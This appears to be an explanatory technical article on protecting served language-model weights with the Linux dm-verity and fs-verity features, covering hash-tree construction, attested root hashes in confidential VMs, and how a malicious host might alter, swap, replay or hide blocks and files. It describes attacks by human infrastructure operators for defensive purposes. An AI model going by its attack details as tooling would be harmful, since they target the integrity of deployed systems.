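# dm-verity and fs-verity for model weights: serving a model from storage checked against one root hash

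## Why attestation at boot leaves out weights loaded later

dm-verity and fs-verity are two features of the Linux kernel that check read-only data against a tree of hashes as the data comes off storage. dm-verity covers a whole disk or partition, fs-verity a single file. Both grew up in operating systems: Chromium OS and Android use dm-verity to detect changes to their system partitions. The weights of a language model, the numerical parameters that training produced, are also a large body of data that nobody should be changing while the model is in service. An operator can therefore protect them in the same way, and can go on to give users evidence of which model is running.

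Consider someone who sends a prompt to a hosted open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, often on the Hugging Face site. The request names the model and a reply comes back. Nothing in the reply shows whether the server holds the published weights, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, in which the operator has rounded the numbers to fewer bits to save memory. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models with hardware-backed privacy, names silent quantization as one of the things a user cannot rule out, along with a context window that shrinks when traffic is heavy. (The context window is partly a matter of server settings, so a check on the weights alone could miss that one.)

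### Hashes, trees and disks

Published weights are files, so they are easy to identify exactly. A checkpoint is the full set of files a server needs to load a model: the weight files, a configuration, and the tokenizer that splits text into the model's input units. A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. Changing a single bit changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same value. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a 140 GB checkpoint, the size in Tinfoil's worked example.

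With one hash over the whole checkpoint, a machine must read all 140 GB before it can trust any of it. The Android Open Source Project accepts this for small partitions that the phone reads only once, such as the boot partition. The phone loads the whole partition into memory, hashes it and compares the result with the expected hash. For larger partitions, Android uses a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. The builder cuts the data into blocks, typically of 4 KB, and hashes each one. For 140 GB, that produces about 34 million hashes, which take up more than a gigabyte. The builder then packs these hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats until a single root hash remains. Changing any data block changes every hash on its path to the root, including the root itself. Checking a block takes only the hashes on that path, so a machine can verify the part it wants now and leave the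 rest for later.

Linux treats a disk as a block device, a numbered sequence of fixed-size blocks on which a file system builds files and directories. It can create virtual block devices through a framework called the device mapper, which also underlies volume management and disk encryption (nelenkov, 2014, *Using KitKat verified boot*). dm-verity is a virtual block device that sits between the real disk and the file system and passes on a block only if its hash matches the hash tree. Otherwise, the program reading the block gets an input/output error, much as if the disk had failed. An inference server, the program that loads the weights and computes replies, can run on top of dm-verity without changes.

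The kernel keeps file data it has read in an area of memory called the page cache and answers later reads from there. dm-verity works below this cache. It hashes a block when the block arrives from the disk, so reading cached data again doesn't trigger a second check. Chromium OS's *Verified Boot*, the undated design document behind dm-verity, relies on this to limit overhead. Tinfoil's description of its own system as verifying "on every read" should be read as covering every read that reaches the disk.

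### What the hardware measures

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host that runs it. In the design described in Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, the processor encrypts that memory so that neither the host's operator nor the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) can read it or tamper with it. As the machine starts, hardware or firmware hashes its code and configuration, and these hashes are called measurements. The hardware then signs an attestation report containing the measurements. A remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the measurements with the values it expects. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper on design principles, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), calls the protected machine a "trusted execution environment" and the report an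 "attestation document".

On Tinfoil's machines, measurement finishes before anything reads the weights. The firmware runs first, followed by the kernel and its initial RAM disk (a small temporary file system for startup), and the processor measures all three. The measurement also covers the kernel command line, the text parameters that the kernel receives at boot. A boot program then compares the machine's configuration file with a hash on that command line. The machine mounts the volumes that hold the weights only after this check, and the inference server starts last.

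The hardware has therefore measured only a loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program inside the protected machine be generic and contain no model, so that it can serve many models. The measurements are then the same whether the disk holds the published weights, a quantized copy or somebody else's fine-tune. Every measurement in the attestation report can be correct while the user still does not know which model answered. Building the weights into the machine image would be one way to solve this, but Tinfoil decided against it because most of the image is infrastructure that different models share, and the weights are far larger. The largest model in its benchmarks takes up 554 GB.

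The remedy is to attest the expected root hash together with the code that enforces it. The measured configuration contains the 32-byte root hash, directly or through a file whose hash it contains, and the measured kernel contains dm-verity. From the report, a user can then tell that the machine started with a kernel set up to refuse any block of the weight volume that does not hash up to that root, even if the weights have not yet been read from disk. Both parts are necessary because a root hash has no effect unless code enforces it, and if the host could choose the root hash, dm-verity would accept any tree the host had built to match. In *dm: add verity target*, the change that added dm-verity to the kernel, Patocka, Baines and colleagues make whoever sets up the device responsible for supplying a good root hash, since dm-verity cannot tell a good one from a bad one. The measured software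 must also point the inference server only at the verified volume.

### The adversary

The adversary is the operator of the host or its storage, or an intruder who has taken over either. The adversary can alter bytes on the disk, swap the disk for another or restore an older copy at any time, including between two reads of the same block, but cannot read or write the CVM's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly assume that the attacker has complete control of the machines and network resources around the protected environment, including storage.

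dm-verity's designers had a weaker attacker in mind than someone with physical access to the machine. The Chromium OS document describes an "opportunistic attacker" who comes in through the browser or starts the laptop from a USB stick. It acknowledges that verified boot detects nothing if someone opens the case and rewrites the firmware. In a rented data centre, the people with physical access are the ones under suspicion. The user therefore can't rely on the firmware, as the Chromium OS design did against ordinary attackers who could not overwrite it, and needs a signature from the processor instead.

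Hashing the whole weight volume once after boot doesn't protect weights loaded later, because the hypervisor controls what the CVM receives each time it reads from disk. The hypervisor could return genuine blocks during the check and altered ones a minute later, when the inference server loads the model. Checking a signature on the files and then reading them again has the same weakness, which Tinfoil gives as its reason for not relying on signatures. The CVM could avoid this by keeping the checked bytes in its own memory, but a large model would need hundreds of gigabytes. dm-verity needs less memory because it hashes each block after it arrives in protected memory and passes on those same bytes.

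A fixed root hash also protects against replay, because only one version of each block matches it. If the host restores last month's weight volume and its hash tree, the tree is internally consistent, but its root differs from the one in the measured configuration, so reads fail. Encrypting a writable disk usually gives weaker protection. Tinfoil's documentation, for example, acknowledges that its writable encrypted volumes for customers have integrity protection but no defence against replay of older sectors or of an older copy of the whole disk.

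The host can still start last month's CVM with last month's root hash and disk, and every dm-verity check will pass. The Chromium OS developers ran into the same problem. Pairing the hashes with a particular kernel stopped an attacker from replaying old hashes alone, but not from replaying the old kernel with them. A user of a hosted model has to decide which measurements are current, because the signature on an old configuration remains valid.

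The scheme cannot stop the host from withholding blocks or delivering damaged ones, in which case the model fails to load. It also offers no protection if its assumption about memory is false, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list side-channel attacks and physical attacks on memory among the risks of any such system. The weights also go to a graphics processor, which needs its own protection. Tinfoil's machines check the graphics processor's attestation at boot and abort if the check fails.

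### Integrity, confidentiality and provenance

A root hash establishes integrity, meaning that the server has read the exact bytes expected, but it doesn't stop other people from reading them. This hardly matters for a published model, which anyone can download. The owner of a private model will usually want confidentiality too, which requires encryption. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the weights stay encrypted in storage, and a key-management service releases the key only after the protected machine presents a valid attestation document. Tinfoil describes a design in which the owner encrypts the weight disk with dm-crypt (the device mapper's encryption target), gives the key only to an attested machine, and uses dm-verity to check the contents. Users of such a private model can confirm that the same weights are used every time without seeing them.

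A root hash doesn't show who made the weights, and dm-verity will enforce the hash of a sabotaged model like any other. The usual way to establish provenance is for the publisher to sign the files digitally, which can show that a given developer released the checkpoint; Tinfoil cites Sigstore's model-signing project as an example. If a model is published and its packing is reproducible, anyone can instead download the checkpoint from its official page, rebuild the volume and compare root hashes, though they must still trust that page.

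### From laptops to model weights

dm-verity began as a way to avoid a slow boot. The Chromium OS team wanted to detect tampering with the root file system, which was then about 75 MB, or some 19,200 blocks of 4 KB. Hashing one block took between 0.2 and 0.5 milliseconds on the processors of the time, so a full check before startup would have cost the user several seconds (the team's own estimate was at least 5 on a netbook), and they called that delay untenable. Their answer was to check each block on first use. The largest weight image in Tinfoil's benchmarks is more than 7,000 times the size of that file system, and the argument for checking on demand is correspondingly stronger.

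In September 2011 Drewry (2011), one of the Chromium OS developers, asked the kernel mailing list whether anyone was interested in the dm-verity patch, which was smaller than a version posted the year before. Mikulas Patocka of Red Hat wrote the driver that was merged, basing it on the Chromium one. It supported the on-disk format that Chromium OS was already shipping, as version 0, and an improved version 1 for new devices. Kergon (2012) sent the pull request, *device-mapper updates for 3.4*, on 28 March 2012, and the merge commit for Linux 3.4 includes the new target.

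Android followed with version 4.4, which Google released in late 2013. Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* lists it as the first version to support dm-verity. Tinfoil's statement that Android's verified boot has worked this way "since 2013" is therefore right about the introduction, but it slightly overstates the enforcement. Early versions warned the owner of a corrupted device but still let it start, and strict enforcement began only with Android 7.0.

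fs-verity is younger. Biggers (2019), in *fs-verity for 5.4*, asked Linus Torvalds on 15 September 2019 to accept a feature that applied the same kind of tree to individual read-only files, at first on the ext4 and f2fs file systems. Two Android projects planned to use it. An automatic notice from the kernel's pr-tracker-bot (2019) confirmed the merge on 19 September. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page now lists btrfs as a third supported file system.

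Using dm-verity for model weights required no new kernel mechanism. Confidential-computing projects were already putting operating-system images on dm-verity volumes and attesting the root hash. Tinfoil names Confidential Containers and Amazon Linux's attestable machine images as precedents. In February 2026 the company described Modelwrap, its open-source tool for packing a checkpoint into such a volume. It reasoned that weights are like a system image because they are large, nothing writes to them while the model is serving, and their integrity matters. Tinfoil, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, also said it had seen no other inference provider offer as strong a guarantee.

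## How dm-verity checks a disk block against one root hash

dm-verity is a target, the kernel developers' term for a kind of virtual block device that the device mapper can create. To set up a dm-verity device, a program gives the kernel ten values in a fixed order. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* defines them.

Tinfoil has published enough detail to fill in these values for a real model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. The configuration example in Tinfoil's *Model weights* identifies the packed weights by a string with three parts: the root hash, the number 62578683904 and a volume identifier. The number is a position in bytes. According to Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the code documentation for its packing tool, everything before that position is data, and the hash tree starts one block of 4,096 bytes after it. (The block in between holds a header, which the machine serving the model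 ignores.)

| Parameter | Meaning | Value for Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format version | 0 for the original Chromium OS layout, 1 for the current one | 1 |
| Data device | The device that holds the data | The packed image |
| Hash device | The device that holds the hash tree, which may be the same one | The same image |
| Data block size | Bytes in each data block | 4,096 |
| Hash block size | Bytes in each block of hashes | 4,096 |
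| Number of data blocks | How much of the data device to expose | 15,277,999 |
| Hash start | Where the tree begins on the hash device, in hash blocks | 15,278,000 |
| Algorithm | The hash function | SHA-256 |
| Root digest | The root hash | 0900ca6b…7e1276ab |
| Salt | Extra bytes that go into every hash | SHA-256 of the model's name and revision |

The number of data blocks comes from the position in the string, since 62,578,683,904 bytes divided by 4,096 is exactly 15,277,999.

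*dm verity target.c* (Patocka, 2012) rejects invalid values. Block sizes must be powers of two, a data block can't be larger than a page of memory, and the root digest must have the length that the hash algorithm produces. Once the device exists, the kernel refuses every write to it and every read beyond the last data block. Optional settings can follow the ten values. Some change what happens after a failed check, and one, `check_at_most_once`, skips the check when the kernel reads the same data block from disk again.

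### Building the tree

In format 1, dm-verity computes the hash of a block as

H(salt ‖ block)

where H is the chosen hash function and ‖ means joining two strings of bytes end to end. Format 0 puts the salt after the block instead. The same formula applies to blocks of data and to blocks of hashes.

The usual tool for building the tree is a command-line program documented in the 2024 manual page *veritysetup*. It hashes the data blocks in order and packs the hashes into hash blocks of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so each hash block holds 128 of them. The hashes of data blocks 0 to 127 go into one hash block, those of blocks 128 to 255 into the next, and so on. The program then hashes these hash blocks and packs the results in the same way, repeating the process until a single hash block remains, the root block. It prints the hash of this block, the root hash, for the user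 to keep somewhere safe.

For the Gemma volume, this takes four levels. The kernel numbers them from the bottom, so level 0 contains the hashes of the data blocks.

| Level | Number of hash blocks | Data that one full hash block covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (root block) | 1 | 1 TiB |
| 2 | 8 | 8 GiB |
| 1 | 933 | 64 MiB |
| 0 | 119,360 | 512 KiB |

Each count is the one below it divided by 128 and rounded up, starting from 15,277,999 data blocks, so the last block on a level is usually partly full. The final level-0 block contains 47 hashes, and the root block contains eight. Each block's hash also covers its unused space, so nobody can hide anything there.

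The tree has 120,302 hash blocks, or about 493 MB, which is 0.79% of the data size. This percentage hardly changes with model size, because level 0 needs 32 bytes for every 4,096 bytes of data, or 0.78%, and the levels above add less than a hundredth of that. Tinfoil measured an overhead of about 0.8% for models from 549 MB to 554 GB. The depth also changes slowly. The root block has room for 128 entries, so four levels are enough for any volume up to 1 TiB, including the 554 GB one.

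dm-verity's tree has a branching factor of 128, but popular accounts often describe it as binary, with each node made from a pair of hashes. Tinfoil's article introduces Merkle trees this way, although it later gives the correct branching factor. Research papers make the same mistake. *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2024) calls dm-verity's design "a balanced, binary tree", and *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) contains the same description. For a 1 TB disk with 268 million blocks, dm-verity's tree has four levels, whereas Burke and colleagues calculate that a binary tree would have a height of 28. A binary tree that stored all its hashes would also take up about 1.6% of the size of the data, twice what Tinfoil measured.

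Burke and colleagues found that a binary hash tree cut throughput by 60% to 75%, but they tested a writable disk with a workload of 99% writes. Those figures are a poor guide to the performance of dm-verity, which is read-only and uses a different tree.

### From the disk to the root hash

dm-verity stores the tree one level at a time, starting with the root block, and keeps the hash blocks of each level in order. It can therefore find the hashes for any data block by arithmetic. Take data block 9,000,000, which starts about 36.9 GB into the Gemma image. Dividing 9,000,000 by 128 gives 70,312 with a remainder of 64, so its hash is entry 64 of hash block 70,312 on level 0 (counting from zero). Dividing 70,312 by 128 gives 549 with a remainder of 40, which locates the hash of that hash block on level 1. Two more divisions complete the path.

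| Level | Hash block within the level | Block number on the disk | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 15,278,000 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 15,278,005 | 37 |
| 1 | 549 | 15,278,558 | 40 |
| 0 | 70,312 | 15,349,254 | 64 |

Suppose that the machine has just started and has no hashes in memory. A read of this block then goes as follows.

1. The file system asks for data block 9,000,000. dm-verity passes the request to the disk underneath and begins fetching the hash blocks that it will need.
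2. When the data arrives, dm-verity looks in its cache for a verified copy of the level-0 hash block. It finds none, so it goes to the top of the tree and takes the root hash from its parameters as the expected value.
3. It hashes the root block with the salt and compares the result with the expected value. If they match, it marks its copy of the root block as verified, and entry 4 becomes the new expected value.
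4. It does the same with the hash blocks on levels 2, 1 and 0, taking entries 37, 40 and 64 in turn.
5. It hashes the data block and compares the result with entry 64. If they match, the file system receives the data.

By default, the read fails if there is a mismatch at any step. The machine computes five hashes, over about 20 KB in total, to deliver 4 KB of data.

Textbook descriptions usually work in the opposite direction, from the leaf up to the root. In *A space- and time-efficient Implementation of the Merkle Tree Traversal Algorithm* (2014), for example, a verifier receives a leaf and its authentication path, which is one sibling hash from each level. The verifier combines the leaf with its sibling, then combines the result with the next sibling, and continues up to the root. dm-verity doesn't need a separate list of siblings because each hash block already contains all of them. Both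 directions accept the same data, but working downwards means dm-verity checks each hash block before relying on any hash in it.

A sequential read needs far fewer hashes. Data block 9,000,001 uses entry 65 of the level-0 hash block that dm-verity has just verified, so dm-verity takes the expected hash from its cache and hashes only the data. It does the same for every block up to 9,000,063, which uses the last entry. Block 9,000,064 needs the next hash block on level 0. dm-verity starts from the root again, but it has already marked the hash blocks on levels 3, 2 and 1 as verified and only has to look up their entries. That read therefore takes two hashes, one for the new hash block and one for the data. dm-verity needs a new hash block on level 1 only once every 64 MiB.

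Reading the whole Gemma image in order takes one hash for each data block and one for each hash block, if the cache keeps each hash block while the data it covers is being read. That comes to 15,398,301 hashes, or about 1.008 per data block. Loading a model is mostly this kind of read, so checking it takes about as much work as hashing the weights once.

dm-verity also reads ahead in the tree. With the default setting, it fetches level-0 hash blocks in groups of 64, enough for 32 MiB of data. Patocka's comments in the source recommend this for disks that are slow at jumping between the data and the hashes. Fetching a hash block early doesn't make it trusted, and dm-verity still checks it before using any of its entries. If the kernel drops a hash block to free memory, dm-verity checks it again after the next read from disk.

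### Why a match is enough

If dm-verity accepts a block as data block 9,000,000, it is the block that the builder hashed, unless somebody has found two different blocks with the same hash under the same salt. Before accepting it, dm-verity checks four hash blocks, from the top of the tree down, and then the data block itself. If the data block differed from the builder's, one of these five blocks would be the first to differ from its counterpart in the builder's tree. Every block above that one would be genuine, so dm-verity would have checked it against the hash that the builder computed. Since it passed, it would have the same hash as the builder's block despite being different.

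The argument depends on four assumptions. The first is that the hash function is strong. A second-preimage attack finds a different block with the same hash as a given block. A collision attack finds any two blocks that share a hash, which is much easier because the attacker can choose both. For an ideal hash function with n bits of output, trial and error takes about 2^n attempts to find a second preimage and 2^(n/2) to find a collision. SHA-256 has 256 bits of output, so the numbers are 2^256 and 2^128.

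A malicious host needs a second preimage, because the blocks in the volume already exist. It can try to match any of the 15.4 million data and hash blocks at once, which reduces the work to about 2^232 attempts, still far from feasible. A malicious publisher has an easier attack, because they could prepare two versions of a block with the same hash, release the harmless one and have an accomplice serve the other. Preventing this in general requires a collision-resistant hash algorithm. The kernel documentation gives "sha1" as an example of an algorithm name, but researchers have been able to produce SHA-1 collisions since 2017.

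The root hash must come from a trusted source because, as the kernel documentation warns, "there is no other authenticity beyond this point". On Tinfoil's machines, the hash comes from the measured configuration, as Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* explains.

The other parameters need the same protection, which is easier to overlook. dm-verity hashes data blocks and hash blocks the same way, so you can't tell from a hash which kind of block it came from. Suppose a host could tell the kernel that the Gemma volume has 119,360 data blocks and supply the level-0 hash blocks as the data. The existing levels 1 to 3 would form the tree above them, with the same root hash, so dm-verity would accept 489 MB of hashes in place of 62.6 GB of weights. No inference server could load those hashes as a model, but the example shows that a root hash identifies the data only in combination with the number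 of data blocks.

Designers of tree-based hash functions usually avoid this ambiguity by adding extra bits to each node. For example, *Asymptotic Analysis of Plausible Tree Hash Modes for SHA-3* (2017) adopts a coding that records how many children a node has, so a verifier can tell a leaf from a node higher up. *Optimization of Tree Modes for Parallel Hash Functions* (2015) describes marking the root so that no other node can be mistaken for it. dm-verity doesn't mark nodes and relies on parameters fixed in advance, since the data's size and the rules for building the tree completely determine the tree's shape. Modelwrap also fixes these parameters in advance and takes none of them from the disk. The machine gets the data's size from the attested configuration, and the format, algorithm and block sizes are constants in Tinfoil's code.

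Finally, the kernel has to run the check as written, and its memory has to be protected from the attacker. An attacker who could write to that memory could replace the expected hash, mark a forged hash block as verified, or change the weights after dm-verity had checked them. On a CVM, both conditions depend on the processor's memory protection and the measurement of the kernel.

### Changed, swapped, missing and old blocks

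Suppose first that the host flips one bit in data block 9,000,000. The block's hash no longer matches entry 64 of its level-0 hash block. The host can write the new hash into that entry, but then the hash block no longer matches entry 40 of its parent block on level 1. If the host keeps updating entries this way, the mismatch moves up to level 2, then to the root block, and finally to the root hash in the kernel's parameters, which the host can't change.

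Swapping two genuine blocks also fails, because dm-verity chooses the hash entry by the number of the requested block, and nothing stored on the disk affects this choice. If the host returns block 5 when the file system asks for block 6, dm-verity compares the hash of block 5 with the entry for block 6. The read succeeds only if the two blocks have identical contents, in which case the swap makes no difference. Swapping the two entries as well would change their hash block and cause a mismatch on the level above.

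The host might instead cut off the end of the image. In the Gemma image, the hash tree comes after the data, so this removes part of the tree first, and the kernel won't create the device because the hash area is too small. Understating the number of data blocks would be more effective if the host could do it. With a count of 15,277,998 instead of 15,277,999, all four levels of the tree would keep their sizes and positions, every remaining block would pass verification, and dm-verity would hide the last block. The attested size prevents this. Extra data is harmless because the kernel exposes only the stated number of blocks.

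An old image fails at the first comparison because the hash of its root block doesn't match the current root hash. Burke and colleagues point out that a checksum stored next to each block would not catch an old image, because the host could return an old block with its old checksum and the two would still match. dm-verity also rejects old data blocks mixed into a current image, unless they are identical to the current ones. An old image passes dm-verity only after a restart with the old configuration, and the attestation report then describes the old release.

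### What the salt adds

The salt is not a secret, and dm-verity doesn't use it as a key. Anyone who knows it can compute a valid tree for any data, but cannot make the kernel accept a different root hash. The kernel feeds the salt into the hash function once, when it sets up the device, then starts each block's hash from the saved state.

If each volume has a different salt, an attacker searching for a second preimage can test each attempt against only one volume's blocks. Without salts, a block would have the same hash in every volume, and the attacker could compare each attempt with the blocks of every published model at once. SHA-256 is strong enough that salting makes little practical difference, but it adds almost no overhead.

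Modelwrap derives its salt by hashing the model's name and revision, so anyone who repacks the same release gets the same tree. This also makes it harder for a malicious publisher to prepare a pair of colliding blocks. For a model on Hugging Face, the revision is a commit hash that depends on the published files. The publisher must choose the harmless block before learning the salt, and changing the block afterwards changes the salt. Finding a second block that collides with it is then close to a second-preimage problem, assuming the publisher cannot control the commit hash.

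The salt doesn't hide the volume's contents. Identical blocks in the same volume still have identical hashes, because a block's hash doesn't depend on its position. Someone with a copy of a private model could also check whether a service is using that model by packing the copy with the same name and revision and comparing root hashes.

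## How fs-verity protects single files, and what it leaves uncovered

dm-verity needs a whole volume that nobody writes to. An operator who keeps several models on one writable disk, and adds or deletes them one at a time, can't fix a root hash for that disk. fs-verity suits this arrangement better because each file has its own hash tree, and the files around it can keep changing. Debian's *fsverity.rst*, a copy of the kernel's own documentation from Linux 6.17, recommends dm-verity for read-only file systems and fs-verity for files that people install or update separately on a writable one.

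### Enabling fs-verity on a file

Publishers usually split a large checkpoint into several weight files, called shards. To protect a shard of, for example, 5,000,000,000 bytes on an ext4 disk, an installer uses an ioctl, a system call for operations other than ordinary reading and writing.

1. The installer opens the shard read-only and calls `FS_IOC_ENABLE_VERITY`. The arguments, which the Linux kernel documentation defines, include a hash algorithm, a block size, an optional salt and an optional signature. The call fails if any process has the shard open for writing.
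2. The kernel reads the whole shard and builds a tree of the same shape as dm-verity's. For this shard the tree takes up about 39 MB. If something interrupts the work, the file stays as it was.
3. The file system stores the tree. ext4 and f2fs put it in the same file, past the end of the data, starting at the next multiple of 64 KiB. Here that is byte 5,000,003,584. The recorded file size doesn't change, so programs that read the shard never see the tree. btrfs keeps the tree in separate records.
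4. The file system marks the shard as a verity file. After that no program can open it for writing or shorten it, whatever its permissions, and the kernel offers no way to remove the mark.

From then on, a read of altered data fails, as it does under dm-verity.

A publisher can't ship the hash tree along with the shard. Copying a verity file produces an ordinary file, so an operator who puts a checkpoint on ten servers has to hash it ten times. The original design allowed prebuilt trees, but the developers dropped them to simplify the interface, reasoning that people install a file once and use it many times. Tools that build complete file-system images can avoid rehashing by copying existing trees through another ioctl, available since Linux 5.12.

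### The file digest

The root hash of a tree doesn't identify a file by itself. With dm-verity, a host that could lie about the size of a volume could present a level of hashes as the data. fs-verity has the same problem. With fs-verity, the kernel also pads the last block of a file with zeros before hashing it, so adding 100 zero bytes to the end of a 5,000-byte file doesn't change its root hash.

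fs-verity resolves both ambiguities with a descriptor, a structure of 256 bytes that contains the root hash and everything needed to interpret it.

| Field | Bytes |
| --- | --- |
| Version, hash algorithm, block size and salt length | 4 |
| File size | 8 |
| Root hash | 64 |
| Salt | 32 |
| Reserved, always zero | 148 |

The fs-verity file digest is the hash of this descriptor. The two files in the example differ in the size field, so their digests differ. Unlike a dm-verity root hash, the digest covers the size and the tree parameters.

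A second ioctl, `FS_IOC_MEASURE_VERITY`, returns the digest as quickly for a 5 GB shard as for a configuration file, because the kernel doesn't reread the data. The digest identifies the contents that the kernel will enforce. It doesn't show that every byte on the disk is intact, because the kernel detects a damaged block only when something reads it.

A file's fs-verity digest is different from its ordinary SHA-256 hash, so an operator can't compare it with a hash on a download page and has to compute the expected value from a trusted copy, using the same salt and block size. The kernel developers provide command-line tools, fsverity-utils, for working with these digests. For private models, ext4 can combine fs-verity with its own file encryption. The digest then applies to the decrypted contents, so it is the same on every machine even though each encrypts the file differently.

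### File systems, and the unfinished work on XFS

ext4 and f2fs have supported fs-verity since Linux 5.4, and btrfs since 5.15. XFS, the default file system of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, is the notable absentee.

On 20 May 2026, Red Hat's Andrey Albershteyn posted the tenth version of *fs-verity support for XFS with post EOF merkle tree* (2026), a series of 22 patches, ten months after the first version. The maintainers planned to take it into Linux 7.2. On 4 June, Christian Brauner applied the patches that change iomap, shared code that XFS uses for reading and writing files, and Carlos Maiolino, who maintains XFS, promised to deal with the rest the following week. But on 24 June a bot could match only four of the 22 patches to commits, and none of the four changed XFS itself. On 11 July, syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from an automated kernel-testing service, still listed the series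 as a "patch under review".

The commit history of the fs-verity directory in a Linux kernel (2026) source tree, with entries up to 4 August, contains one preparatory patch from the series, for hashing blocks of zeros, but not the other changes XFS needs there. XFS support was therefore still unmerged in early August, after the window for new features in Linux 7.2 had closed. Operators with existing XFS storage would need a later release, but a new weight disk can be formatted as ext4.

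### Who decides whether a digest is acceptable

If the host rewrites a shard along with its tree and descriptor, every check in the kernel passes and only the digest changes. On its own, fs-verity detects only accidental damage. To detect deliberate changes, something outside fs-verity must compare the digest with an expected value, and Linux offers several ways to do this.

On a CVM, the measured boot program can open each file, get its digest from the kernel and compare it with a list. The kernel loads the descriptor from disk when a program opens the file. A February 2026 Linux kernel commit message explains that the kernel discards this information only when it drops its in-memory record of the file. If the boot program closes a shard after checking it and the inference server later opens it by name, the kernel may load a different descriptor that the host has put there in the meantime.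 The boot program can prevent this by keeping each file open until the server has opened it too.

**Built-in signatures.** The installer can supply a signature when it enables fs-verity, and the kernel then checks the signature against a set of trusted certificates whenever a program opens the file. The developers advise great care with this feature. It doesn't require any file to have fs-verity, so an attacker can substitute an ordinary file. The kernel trusts the same keys for every verity file on the machine, doesn't check whether a certificate has expired, and doesn't support Ed25519, a signature scheme that many new designs use. A more basic problem for weights is that the signed data doesn't identify a model, file name or version. It contains only a fixed marker, the name of the hash algorithm, the length of the digest and the digest itself, so the kernel will accept last year's shard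 with last year's signature as long as it still trusts the key.

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is a part of the kernel that applies one policy to files across the whole machine. It can measure files or appraise them. Measurement adds each file's digest to a log for a remote party to judge later, but doesn't block access. Appraisal refuses access to any file without a valid signature in its attributes. IMA normally hashes a whole file before its first use, which is slow for a 5 GB shard, but it can use the fs-verity digest instead. Appraisal would work for weights because IMA policies can apply to ordinary reads.

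Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) is a security module that allows or denies operations according to fixed properties of a file. A policy can list individual fs-verity digests or require a valid built-in signature. IPE can also refuse files that lack fs-verity, which built-in signatures alone don't do. However, it governs operations such as running a program or loading a kernel module, not reading a data file. IPE could keep an unapproved inference server from starting, but it wouldn't stop an approved one from loading the wrong weights.

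### Four changes to a sharded checkpoint

All of these methods check files one at a time, but the files in a checkpoint must also belong together. Suppose a disk holds a published model and a fine-tuned version of it in separate directories. Each directory contains four shards, an index listing which shard holds each tensor (an array of weights), a configuration file and the tokenizer files. Every file has fs-verity enabled. At startup, a trusted program checks each file it finds against a list of approved digests that doesn't include file names.

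The table shows what happens if the host makes one change to the disk before startup. In the last column, the program uses a manifest instead of the plain list. The manifest pairs every file's path with its digest, so the program also rejects missing and unlisted files.

| Change | fs-verity alone | Plain list of digests | Complete manifest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two shards exchange names | No error | Accepts | Rejects |
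| An ordinary file replaces the configuration | No error | Rejects | Rejects |
| A shard disappears | No error | Accepts | Rejects |
| An extra file appears | No error | Rejects, unless its digest is on the list | Rejects |

Swapping two shards of the same model probably does little harm. In the common safetensors format, each shard contains the names of its own tensors, so the server either finds the tensors anyway or stops with an error. Swapping the published model's third shard with the fine-tune's is much worse. The tensor names and shapes match, so the server can load a hybrid that nobody trained or released, even though every digest on the disk is still approved.

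The plain list catches the replaced configuration only because the program requires a digest for every file, and the kernel returns an error when asked for the digest of a file without fs-verity enabled. A program that checked only the shards would miss the replacement. The smaller files matter because the tokenizer's configuration often includes the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model receives. A host that could edit the template could add hidden instructions to every conversation without changing the weights.

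A missing shard causes no fs-verity error because fs-verity checks a file only when a program reads it. A loader that follows the index will stop, but one that reads whatever shards it finds may continue with an incomplete model.

An extra file is dangerous when the loader chooses files by name. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, looks for a single file called `model.safetensors` before it looks for the index of a sharded checkpoint. If the host adds a file with that name, the library loads it and ignores the four verified shards next to it. The extra file might even be on the approved list if the disk also holds a smaller, single-file model.

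### Manifests and composefs

These gaps exist because the digest covers only the contents and size of one file. A file's name is stored in its directory, and `FS_IOC_ENABLE_VERITY` returns an error if a program calls it on a directory. Programs can still rename, delete and link to verity files and change their owners, permissions and timestamps. The developers deliberately allowed this because Linux already had an "immutable" flag that prevents such changes, and because fs-verity's main users are package managers, which need to replace files.

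A manifest supplies the missing information. If the measured configuration contains the manifest's 32-byte hash, that hash again determines the entire checkpoint. But the host can still rewrite the disk's directories after the trusted program checks the files, so the trusted program has to make sure that the inference server uses only the files the program checked.

The alternative is to store the names in a verified file-system image that the kernel consults whenever a program opens a file. composefs, an open-source project for container and operating-system images, does this by combining fs-verity with EROFS, a read-only kernel file system, and overlayfs, a kernel feature that presents several directory trees as one.

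1. The installer puts each of the model's files into a common store on the writable disk, enables fs-verity on it and names it after its digest.
2. A tool builds a small EROFS image of the model's directory. The image contains the names, permissions and directory structure. In place of a shard's contents, it has the shard's location in the store and its expected fs-verity digest.
3. The image is itself a file with fs-verity enabled. At startup, a trusted program checks the image's digest against the value in the measured configuration and mounts it, with overlayfs set to require a matching digest for every file.
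4. When the inference server opens the third shard, overlayfs looks up the name in the image, opens the corresponding file in the store and compares the two digests. If they differ, or if the stored file has no fs-verity, the open fails. Otherwise the server gets the file, and fs-verity checks the data as the server reads it.

All four changes now fail or have no effect. If the host swaps two files in the store, neither has the digest that the image specifies for it. If the host replaces the configuration with an ordinary file, that file has no fs-verity digest. If the host deletes a shard, the shard's name still appears in the directory, but opening it produces an error. The server cannot see an extra file in the store because no name in the image leads to it.

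### Choosing between dm-verity and fs-verity

| | dm-verity | fs-verity alone | fs-verity with composefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit protected | A whole volume | The contents of one file | A directory tree and the contents of its files |
| Names, permissions and set of files | Protected | Unprotected | Protected |
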